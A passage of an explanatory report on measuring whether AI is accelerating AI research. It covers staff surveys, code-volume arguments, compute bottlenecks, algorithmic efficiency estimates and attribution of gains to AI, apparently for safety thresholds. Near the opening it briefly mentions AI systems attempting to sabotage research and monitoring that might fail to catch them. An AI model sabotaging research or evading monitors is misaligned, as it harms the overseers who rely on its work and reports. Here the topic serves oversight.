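The rest take longer. To find out how often AI's work contains errors that reviewers missed, a company has to define what counts as an error and then recheck the work, which is harder for an analysis of an experiment than for code. Counting attempts by AI to sabotage research requires monitoring that can catch them, and a low count might only mean the monitoring is bad. Recording AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, is simpler, since the company could add a few questions to the form that managers already sign. But managers may play down how much they relied on AI, and the answers reveal company strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this information confidentially and publish only industry totals.

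In the table below, the direction of the bias is whether a measure tends to be too high or too low as an estimate of AI's effect on research progress.

| Measure | What it captures | Typical bias | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey on speed | Time saved on the work people do now | Includes tasks nobody would have done by hand | Too high |
| Staff survey on value | Worth of a person's output | Optimism, and volunteers who like AI | Probably too high |
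| AI's share of merged code | Who wrote the code | Ignores the total; tracking misses some AI code | Either |
| Code merged per engineer | Volume of code | Extra, longer or less useful code | Too high |
| Pull requests per developer | Number of changes submitted or merged | Leaves out the added work for reviewers | Too high |
| Session success rate | Whether AI finished without correction | AI judge; staff may stop correcting | Probably too high |
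| Automation index | Share of recorded work that AI leads | New minor tasks; AI rater; position of the line between levels | Probably too high |
| Researcher time use | Which work still needs people | Misses thinking away from the screen | Either |
| Capital share of research spending | Money spent on machines rather than people | Bigger training runs raise it; higher pay lowers it | Either |
| Researcher headcount | How many people do the research | Companies may hire more people while AI does more | Too low |

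## Converting faster staff into faster AI progress

Even if a careful trial shows that a company's researchers get three times as much done with AI, the company's AI progress will probably speed up by much less than that. Work that AI doesn't speed up, the wait for chips and the growing difficulty of discoveries all reduce the gain. According to Infobae, METR cited the difference between individual and company-wide gains as a reason to discount the polls in which Anthropic's staff reported a 12x gain.

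### Research productivity

Economists' standard measure of how much harder discoveries get is research productivity, which *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines as the growth rate of output divided by the effective number of researchers. The paper's best example is the computer chip. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because growth held steady, research productivity fell by about 94%. An earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) put the average fall at 6.8% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields, in medicine and at more than 85% of the firms they examined.

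Bloom and colleagues calculate the "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A firm that spends $300 million on research when such a worker earns $150,000 has 2,000 effective researchers, however many people it employs.

An AI company could calculate the same ratio, with the growth rate of its algorithmic efficiency as the output. The input is harder to define, because the company pays for staff, chips to run experiments, and chips to run the AI models that help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Suppose a company spends 40% on staff, 50% on experiments and 10% on running AI models. In one year it doubles its staff, triples its experiment compute and runs ten times as much AI. Its research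 input grows by a factor of 2^0.4 × 3^0.5 × 10^0.1, or about 2.9. If algorithmic efficiency triples that year, as it did the year before, research productivity has fallen by about 65%.

Measured research productivity depends on whether the assessor counts AI models as an input. If the assessor does, the models' work shows up as extra research effort, and if not, it shows up as higher productivity of the people and chips. Two companies with identical records could therefore report different productivity trends. Leaving the models out seems more useful for a threshold. Productivity normally falls from year to year, so a company where it stops falling has either made a lucky discovery or started getting real help from AI.

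### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law gives the simplest conversion from a faster task to a faster job. Suppose a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change. If the job used to take one hour, it now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If half of the job becomes 8x faster, it takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x.

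The law assumes that every job needs the same mix of work as before, so somebody who finishes 1.8 times as many jobs also writes 1.8 times as much code. It can't describe Anthropic, where engineers merge eight times as much. They must have started using code for things they used to do another way or not at all.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that this shift shows how much researchers have gained. He concludes that eight times as much code implies an uplift of more than 2x, even if AI helps only with coding. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

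He then varies how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking or talking to colleagues. If it can't substitute at all, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. AI could then at most free the half of the week spent on coding, which would double the other work and therefore the code. An eightfold rise in code would be impossible.

If research output is instead the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, researchers still do best to split their time evenly between the two. Code then rises eightfold while other work stays the same, so uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and its elasticity of substitution is 1. An elasticity of 0 means the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, and higher values mean one input can more easily replace the other.

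| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding that would produce 8x the code | Share of time on coding now | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None would | n/a | n/a |
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Kwa rules out 0.3 because that value implies that Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more. The other values in the range all give nearly the same uplift, because eight times as much code can mean either that coding became extremely fast and extra code is worth little, or that it became moderately fast and extra code is worth a lot.

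This stability is partly luck, because the elasticity has almost no effect when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, and 8 is close to that. With 20 times as much code, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 3.4x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x at an elasticity of 2. An assessor who uses his method in a year or two, with a larger increase in code output, will need to know the elasticity.

The assumption about coding time matters much more. Under Cobb-Douglas, uplift is 8 raised to the power of the share of time once spent coding, so it falls below 2x if that share was under a third. The hypothetical researcher who spent 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code would have an uplift of 1.7x. Kwa assumes a share of one half because that was about the median of what people told him was reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

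Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.33x and 2.66x when he assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code.

The more serious objections concern the code count. One is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. Ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial finished tasks both with and without AI, and their AI tasks had somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, which cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts verbosity explains much more than that, because code per person more than doubled between late 2025 and early 2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

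Researchers may also use AI to write code that barely helps. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used it to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, eight times as much code amounts to only 2.7 times as much useful code, and uplift is 1.6x. People may also code with AI too much because they enjoy it, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time well.

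Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and he acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He notes that his figures leave out any help with other work, where a 1.3x speed-up would raise 2.83x to 3.22x. His argument is good evidence that coding isn't held back by a strict bottleneck, but weak evidence about whether uplift is above or below 2x, because modest changes to the coding share, the length of the code or its usefulness can each move the estimate from one side of 2x to the other.

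### Ideas that wait for chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other preliminary runs, and only 10% for the final training of its models.

The usual way to include compute is another Cobb-Douglas function, in which the speed of software progress is staff output raised to one power multiplied by experiment compute raised to another. With an illustrative labour exponent of 0.4, a 2.8x uplift in staff output with no extra compute makes software progress 2.8^0.4, or about 1.5, times as fast. Cotra's equal weighting amounts to an exponent of 0.5, which gives 1.7x. Kwa uses 0.55, a figure from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives 1.8x.

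A small change in the exponent greatly changes the uplift a company needs to reach a threshold. Doubling the pace of software progress requires an uplift of 3.5x if the exponent is 0.55 and 5.7x if it is 0.4. Kwa treats 3.5x as roughly the point where Anthropic's threshold would be met. But in Anthropic's example of a doubling, training compute keeps growing at its usual rate and algorithms have to improve three times as fast. That requires an uplift of 7.4x with an exponent of 0.55 and almost 16x with 0.4.

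On this reasoning, the staff polls at Anthropic could be right. With an exponent of 0.4, a 12x uplift speeds up software progress 2.7-fold. If software normally accounts for half the growth in effective compute, the overall pace rises 1.85-fold, close to the 1.9x that METR measured. The match is mostly a coincidence. An exponent of 0.5 would give 2.2x, and the poll concerned the newest model, while the benchmark figure covers a whole year.

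One way to choose an input's exponent is to use its share of a company's research spending. The two are equal if the company divides its budget well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would turn 2.8x into 1.4x. The method relies on the company's beliefs about what is useful, which could be wrong. It also understates the importance of chips when a company can't buy as many as it wants.

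The exponent also stays the same however large the uplift gets, which may be unrealistic. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They compiled 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how much more compute per researcher the companies used as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

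A second version of the estimate accounts for larger models needing larger test runs. It measures how many near-full-size experiments a company could run instead of how much raw compute it had. The elasticity came out at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from 0, the value at which labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions. Under this version, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

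In the table below, labour has a weight of 0.4 and experiment compute doesn't grow.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Software speed-up from 2.8x uplift | Software speed-up from 12x uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 1 | 1.5x | 2.7x |
| 2.58 | 1.6x | 4.3x |

Whitfill and Wu rightly urge caution about both estimates. When they calculated compute prices differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the line at 1 that separates substitutes from complements. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If experiments really used 90% of the combined total that year, research compute was nine times training compute. The error matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over the decade, the estimate near zero could be badly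 off.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, but leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called the wait for large experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, though not a decisive one. Improving prompts and tools doesn't require retraining a model, and fine-tuning often uses less than 1% of the original training compute. The labour exponent is therefore probably higher for this work than for redesigning a model's architecture, and a company could raise it by shifting its research towards experiments that need little compute.

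A thousand AI agents doing research on their own at the same time will also repeat some of each other's work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that extra agents make work faster but add little ability to solve harder problems, and that the gains may stop altogether. He concedes that the experimental data are thin. An assessor shouldn't treat tripling the number of agents as equivalent to tripling the speed of staff.

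### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI companies face the same problem as chip makers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency each roughly tripled every year in the recent past, so research input had to triple each year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. In their model, a tool that tripled research input once and then stopped improving would speed up progress for a while but eventually leave the company only one year ahead of where it would have been without the tool. To permanently double the pace of software progress, research input would have to grow ninefold a year.

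Kwa calculates that AI research would go 5.1 times faster if compute grows eightfold in two years and uplift reaches 3.5x. That is less alarming than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that input had to rise ninefold in two years just to hold the pace of progress steady. Kwa's calculation leaves out hiring, which would close much of the gap between 5.1 and nine.

Better models can supply some of the extra input themselves. Davidson gives the example of an AI researcher that halves its own running cost by writing three papers in three months, so the company can run two copies. If the next halving takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Progress keeps speeding up as long as each halving takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

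The fourth condition of Anthropic's doubling test, that acceleration seem likely to grow, depends partly on whether the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself. A company can meet the other conditions even if its loop is too weak to do so, because it may have been adding staff and chips while its AI tools sped up research.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if staff and compute stopped growing. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires roughly 15% better algorithms. On the recent trend, 15% more research effort eventually yields about 15% better algorithms. So AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point also raised a company's research effort by at least 15%.

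Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of 4x. That works out to about 9% a point, well short of 15%, and they think the 4x is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

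The conclusion is sensitive to both the self-reported uplift and the pace of algorithmic progress. The paper uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, an estimate that covers only pretraining, but it also cites a tenfold estimate for all of a company's methods. With the tenfold figure, each 1% increase in research effort produces about twice as much progress, and the threshold drops from 15% a point to about 7%, which 9% would clear. However, the 9% measures what staff get done, and staff are only one input. With a labour exponent of 0.4, it becomes a gain of about 3.5% in total research effort, less than a quarter of what the loop needs on the paper's main figures.

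The Indian Express reports that the 12x staff claimed in Anthropic's October polls was double their claim a few months earlier with the Claude Mythos 5 model. A doubling would exceed 15% per point if the newer model scored less than about five points higher, but the figures come from loose polls of individual productivity.

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. The company's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, with no clear improvement by July. This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a long research project alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes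 can still make the person helping it much faster. Naam says he could be wrong and wants better data.

A loop can also pass the 15% line and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of model training but not another. If two processes each use half of a training run's compute and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the run becomes 1.8 times more efficient, and further gains on that process barely help. Amdahl's law applies here to algorithms, as it did earlier to people. An assessor who sees a sudden rise in efficiency should ask which parts of training it came from and how much more those parts can improve.

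### What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders can't check any of these conversions with the figures published so far. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that AI companies could feasibly share, and a few more items follow from Kwa's argument.

| What the developer would publish | What it would help establish | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing | Uncertain estimates |
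| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by year | Growth in human research input | Estimates of total headcount |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI models | The weight of each input | A rough split of OpenAI's compute in 2024 |
| How researchers divided their time before AI, and how they do now | The coding share, and how well code replaces other work | Guesses |
| A sample of old and new code, graded for length and usefulness | How much of the eightfold rise is real | A small comparison from METR's 2025 trial |
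| Gain in research output from each new model over the last | The strength of the loop | Staff surveys |

The biggest gap is in data on the compute that companies use to run AI models for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but the share of spending can't be calculated from that growth rate without a starting level.

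A company could measure how far labour can replace compute by giving randomly chosen teams more staff, more chips or both. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour in place of the extra people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager answers 1.3x for researchers and 1.5x for compute, the Cobb-Douglas exponents are about 0.38 and 0.58, and the answer for doubling both should be 1.95x. If the answers are instead 1.1x, 1.2x and 2x, the company has a bottleneck, because neither input is much use without the other. These answers are opinions and have the usual faults of surveys, but a manager who competes for chips every week probably has a better idea than an outsider.

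Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions in METR's report make it harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company's reason was that the details would help rivals. That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but a much less convincing one for headcounts or the hours researchers spend on code, which don't tell a rival how to build anything. Spending shares fall in between, since a rival could learn from them how heavily to invest in AI agents. A company could give the shares to an outside reviewer in confidence and publish the resulting multiple with its range.

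## Measuring algorithmic efficiency and tracing gains to AI

Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by more than the gap between the threefold and tenfold yearly rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An assessor needs this rate to work out how much a jump in efficiency adds to the overall pace of progress, and must then find out how much of the jump would have happened without AI.

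### Computation at a fixed level of performance

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers pick a level of performance and track how much training computation developers needed to reach it in different years. If a given score took 1,000 units of computation one year and 250 the next, efficiency rose fourfold.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predicted text. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. Anthropic used the 2.8x figure in its 2024 threshold. Over the same period, bigger training runs improved performance more than better algorithms did.

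Two other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year and an estimate of about 3x from Gundlach and colleagues, who studied open models and divided out the falling price of hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other two are based on different measures, training computation and prices.

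How well a recent model predicts text is a poor guide to what it can do, but most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models reach the top score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and tests whether that scale can be used to detect sudden acceleration. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year on it, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

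To separate algorithms from computation, they used the equation C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation and ln is the natural logarithm. The number k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the training recipe. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain with computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much computation, so efficiency improved about 6x a year.

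The range around that figure is 1x to 50x. The estimate rises to 9x when it includes only the models with the best recipes at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable overall.

Estimates are higher still for catch-up progress, the fall in the computation a later developer needs to match an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and gets 16x to 60x a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the benchmark-stitching paper, accepts that 3x is too low for catch-up progress, and he and MIRI both point out that the 3x figure covers only pretraining. But 60x may be too high, since developers are more likely to have tuned their newer models to the benchmarks.

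| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x–5.3x |
| Open models, with hardware prices divided out | About 3x | Not given |
| Dario Amodei's guess, 2025 | About 4x | Not given |
| Benchmarks, most capable models | About 6x | 1x–50x |
| Benchmarks, models with the best recipes | About 9x | 3x–40x |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025 | No single figure | 16x–60x |

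Latecomers can train on a stronger model's answers, but a company at the frontier can't do this for abilities no model has yet. So an assessor judging a leading company's pace should not compare its catch-up rate with a historical rate for pretraining. A company that reported 30x against a historical 3x would seem to have tripled its pace (ln 30 / ln 3 is 3.1) when it had only changed the definition of the rate.

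### Why the estimates are so far apart

Most of the range in the 6x estimate comes from k. The estimated efficiency gain is 4x a year with the k from Llama 2 and 20x with the k from Llama 3.1. When k is low, extra computation improves performance only a little, so the equation assigns more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They had only 12 models from which to estimate k, because developers usually enlarge their training runs and improve their methods at the same time, and few released models isolate the effect of either change. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

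The equation also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of computation at every model size. If a new method saves nothing on a small model but cuts the computation for a very large one to a third, an assessor who tests only small models will miss the threefold gain.

Reinforcement learning complicates the measurement because the assessor must decide whether to count its computation. Say a developer needed 100 units of pretraining computation to reach some score, and a year later reaches the same score with 20 units of pretraining and 20 of reinforcement learning. Efficiency has improved fivefold if the assessor counts only pretraining, but 2.5-fold if the assessor counts both. If the new model also uses ten times as much computation for each answer, some of the gain came from that extra computation. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, reinforcement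 learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, but the article has little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

Epoch AI thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. That would make it harder for an assessor to tell a company that improved its methods from one that bought a good dataset.

A developer can avoid much of this by running experiments, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* recommends as the best way to improve the evidence in the wider debate. The developer can train small, medium and large models with last year's recipe and with this year's, then compare how much computation each recipe needs to reach the same score. These experiments take chips away from research, and repeating a full-size run would take too many, so the developer still has to extrapolate the savings at the largest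 scale.

### From efficiency to the overall pace

An assessor can combine an efficiency rate with the growth of training compute to calculate the overall pace of progress. In his 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson put the growth of training compute at about 4x a year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 4 × 3, or 12x. If efficiency growth then rises to 9x, which is two ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one, effective compute grows 36x. That equals 1.44 years of growth at 12x, because ln 36 / ln 12 is 1.44, so doubling the pace of algorithmic progress makes overall progress only 1.44 times as fast.

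The usual efficiency rate affects the answer because it determines how much of ordinary progress comes from algorithms. The table assumes compute keeps growing 4x a year.

| Usual efficiency gain per year | Overall pace if algorithms improve twice as fast | How much faster algorithms must improve to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 4.0x |
| 3x | 1.44x | 3.3x |
| 6x | 1.56x | 2.8x |
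| 20x | 1.68x | 2.5x |

An assessor who can't settle on a rate of algorithmic progress can still roughly estimate how much it has accelerated, because much of the error cancels when the new rate is divided by the old one. Suppose a company's capability used to rise 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues and now rises 1.1, with compute growing 4x a year throughout. The k from Llama 2 implies that algorithms used to improve about 4x a year, and the k from Llama 3.1 implies about 25x. Although these old rates are far apart, the first k implies that algorithmic progress is now 3.0 times as fast as before, and the second 2.4 times. The cancellation works only if k stayed the same, and the move to reinforcement learning may have changed it.

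### Tracing a gain to AI

Suppose a company's efficiency growth really has gone from 3x to 9x a year. The assessor then needs the attribution share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively put this share at about 80% for the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Assessors can estimate the share in several ways, all flawed.

The most natural method is to record every improvement that enters the training recipe, how much compute it saves, and who proposed, coded and tested it. Suppose the 9x gain came from a data filter worth 4x and two smaller changes worth 1.5x each. On a logarithmic scale, the filter accounts for 63% of the gain and each smaller change for 18%. A researcher thought of the filter, and AI agents built and tested it. An AI model proposed one of the smaller changes, and people did all the work on the other. AI's share of the gain is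 18% if the company credits whoever had the idea, and 82% if it counts every change AI worked on.

The filter needed both the researcher and the agents, so either could be credited with all of it. Splitting the credit in half gives AI 50%, but that is a convention and doesn't measure speed. A more useful measure is how much later the filter would have arrived without AI. If the researcher would have spent two more weeks coding it by hand, AI brought it forward by two weeks. If she would never have tried it, AI should get much more credit. People have to guess the delay, and they should do so when the project starts, before they know whether it worked.

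Anthropic encountered this problem in the first weeks its staff used Claude Mythos Preview. It followed up several claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

A record also covers the whole year's gain, whereas the attribution share concerns only the gain beyond the 3x a year that people were finding before they had useful AI. AI could have worked on 82% of this year's improvements and still have caused much less than 82% of the speed-up, if staff would have found some of those improvements anyway.

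A company could check its guesses about how much AI helped by having people redo a random sample of finished projects without it. Staff who already know that a data filter works will rebuild it quickly, while outsiders will be slow partly because they don't know the company's code. Giving people the finished idea also tests only how fast they can carry it out. To test whether they would have found it, the company has to give them the original problem, and most of those attempts will probably fail, as most research does. The sample should also include abandoned projects, since AI may save the most time by letting people discard bad ideas early. Every repeat uses chips that the company wants for new work, so the sample will be small.

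An assessor can also use growth accounting, a method economists use to explain why economies grow, to add up the known causes and see what remains. Suppose the company's training compute used to grow 4x a year and now grows 5x, while efficiency growth has gone from 3x to 9x. Overall progress is then 1.53 times as fast, and the faster growth in training compute explains about 17% of the increase. Suppose the company also has 1.5 times as many researchers and chips for experiments as its usual growth would have given it. If research output rises in proportion when both do, this explains another 42%. About the same amount is left over, and AI may be responsible for some or all of it.

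The leftover also includes the effect of every cause the assessor didn't measure, such as luck and ideas borrowed from rivals. It can leave out part of AI's contribution, too. If AI agents generate practice environments for training, an assessor who subtracts the effect of better data also subtracts the agents' contribution to that data.

Outsiders lack most of the data needed for this calculation. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether a bigger training run explains the leap to Claude Mythos Preview, which leaked information placed in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. Its author couldn't find reliable compute figures for recent models, so couldn't separate a one-off increase in size from faster research. According to Mowshowitz, METR had the records to do this at Anthropic, including headcount, training compute and the history of efficiency gains in both pretraining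 and reinforcement learning.

Comparing teams that adopted AI at different times, as He and colleagues did with individual programmers, avoids the need to list every other cause. But He and colleagues could count pull requests every month, while a research team may find only one large efficiency gain a year, so over a few months most teams would have nothing to compare. When one team improves the shared training recipe, every other team also benefits, so the gap between early and late adopters understates AI's effect. The company would also have to give teams access in random order, as in a staggered trial.

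An assessor should also check whether the timing of a speed-up matches the use of AI tools. At Anthropic, the rise in merged code began in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and steepened in 2026, when it began to work alone for longer, which is consistent with a growing role for AI. But faster research in spring may not show up until a model finishes training in autumn, and several other things changed in the same period. Lorica reports that METR thought causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Timing is more useful for ruling AI out than for confirming its role, because the tools can't have caused a speed-up that came before them.

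A wide range for AI's share may be enough to apply Anthropic's doubling test. A rule that applied only when AI alone had doubled the pace would need a much narrower range, which these methods probably can't provide.

### A 52-fold speed-up on a small model

One apparent shortcut is to give an AI a piece of training code and see how much it can improve the code. Anthropic does this with every model it releases. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

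The figures are Anthropic's own, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* notes that nobody had audited them and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Even if they are right, they don't mean that Claude can make frontier training 52 times as fast. If it could, a company whose effective compute normally grows 12x a year would gain about 1.6 years of progress from that one change.

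Anthropic warns against this reading in a footnote. The speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so it recommends comparing models with each other and with the skilled person on the same task. Code that uses 1% of what a chip can do could run up to 100 times as fast. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for the largest training runs. If a run gets 60% of what its chips can deliver, perfect code would make it only 1.67x as fast.

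Large runs also have difficulties that a small model may not, because they spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results and sometimes fail. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Anthropic saw something similar in an AI safety experiment where agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

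Faster code may not count as algorithmic efficiency. A run that does the same calculations in half the time uses the same amount of computation, so the gain shows up as better use of the chips. An assessor who subtracts all growth in compute before looking for AI's contribution would miss this gain, and should therefore track chip use separately.

The test is still good evidence that Claude has become much better at improving code when a computer can score the result. To learn how much this helps the company, an assessor would have to test changes that AI made to real training code on increasingly large models and measure the saving as a share of the whole training run.

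## Using capability scores and task length as proxies

An assessor who can't trace a speed-up through staff hours, chips and training code can still look at the resulting models. If this year's models improve on last year's by twice the usual amount, the pace of progress has doubled, whatever the cause. That improvement is hard to measure. The two main methods are capability indexes and time horizons, and either can currently give a multiple of about 1x or about 2x, depending on choices that look minor.

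### From 38 benchmarks to one scale

Epoch AI's index uses the benchmark-stitching method of Ho and colleagues. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes models from failing most questions to passing most of them. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores, of which the paper had 1,324. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so Ho and colleagues pin it to an old benchmark called WinoGrande, which gets a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

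Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. But a test measures capability much less precisely once models have nearly solved it. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, and the best model's capability improves by 0.55 units a year, the average that Ho and colleagues found. A model with a capability of 2 scores 50%, and its successors in the next three years score 75%, 90% and 96%, so the same yearly gain in capability adds 25 points, then 15, then 6. A two-point error in the 75% score shifts the estimated capability by about five weeks of progress, while the same error in the 96% score shifts it by five to nine months.

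OpenAI has proposed a measure without this problem. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and suggested that developers use this to pace their work. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and keeps falling as long as prediction improves, but it doesn't capture gains made after pretraining.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a single score can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so an index with more programming would give them higher scores. Splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight without changing any questions. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and in 95% of cases the yearly gain was between 0.43 and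 0.64 units.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a deeper objection. He argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each point always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. An assessor who divides one slope by another needs such a scale. Suppose three models, each a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30 on one index and 100, 400 and 900 on a second, which squares the first. Both indexes rank the models identically, but progress is steady on the first and speeds up by two thirds on the second.

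Ho and colleagues get their scale by assuming an S-shaped curve, but a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well. Their best evidence that the scale's units are meaningful is that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each extra unit of capability therefore multiplies task length by a roughly constant factor. This evidence supports their scale only if task length is itself a good scale.

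### Dividing one slope by another

To calculate an acceleration multiple, Ho and colleagues keep only the models that were the most capable at their release and fit a line with one bend, estimating the date of the bend and the slope on each side. In the real data, the bend fell in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. Dividing the second slope by the first gives 1.95x, so the largest break in the record fell just short of the 2x alarm threshold they had set. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the multiple was about 1.7x.

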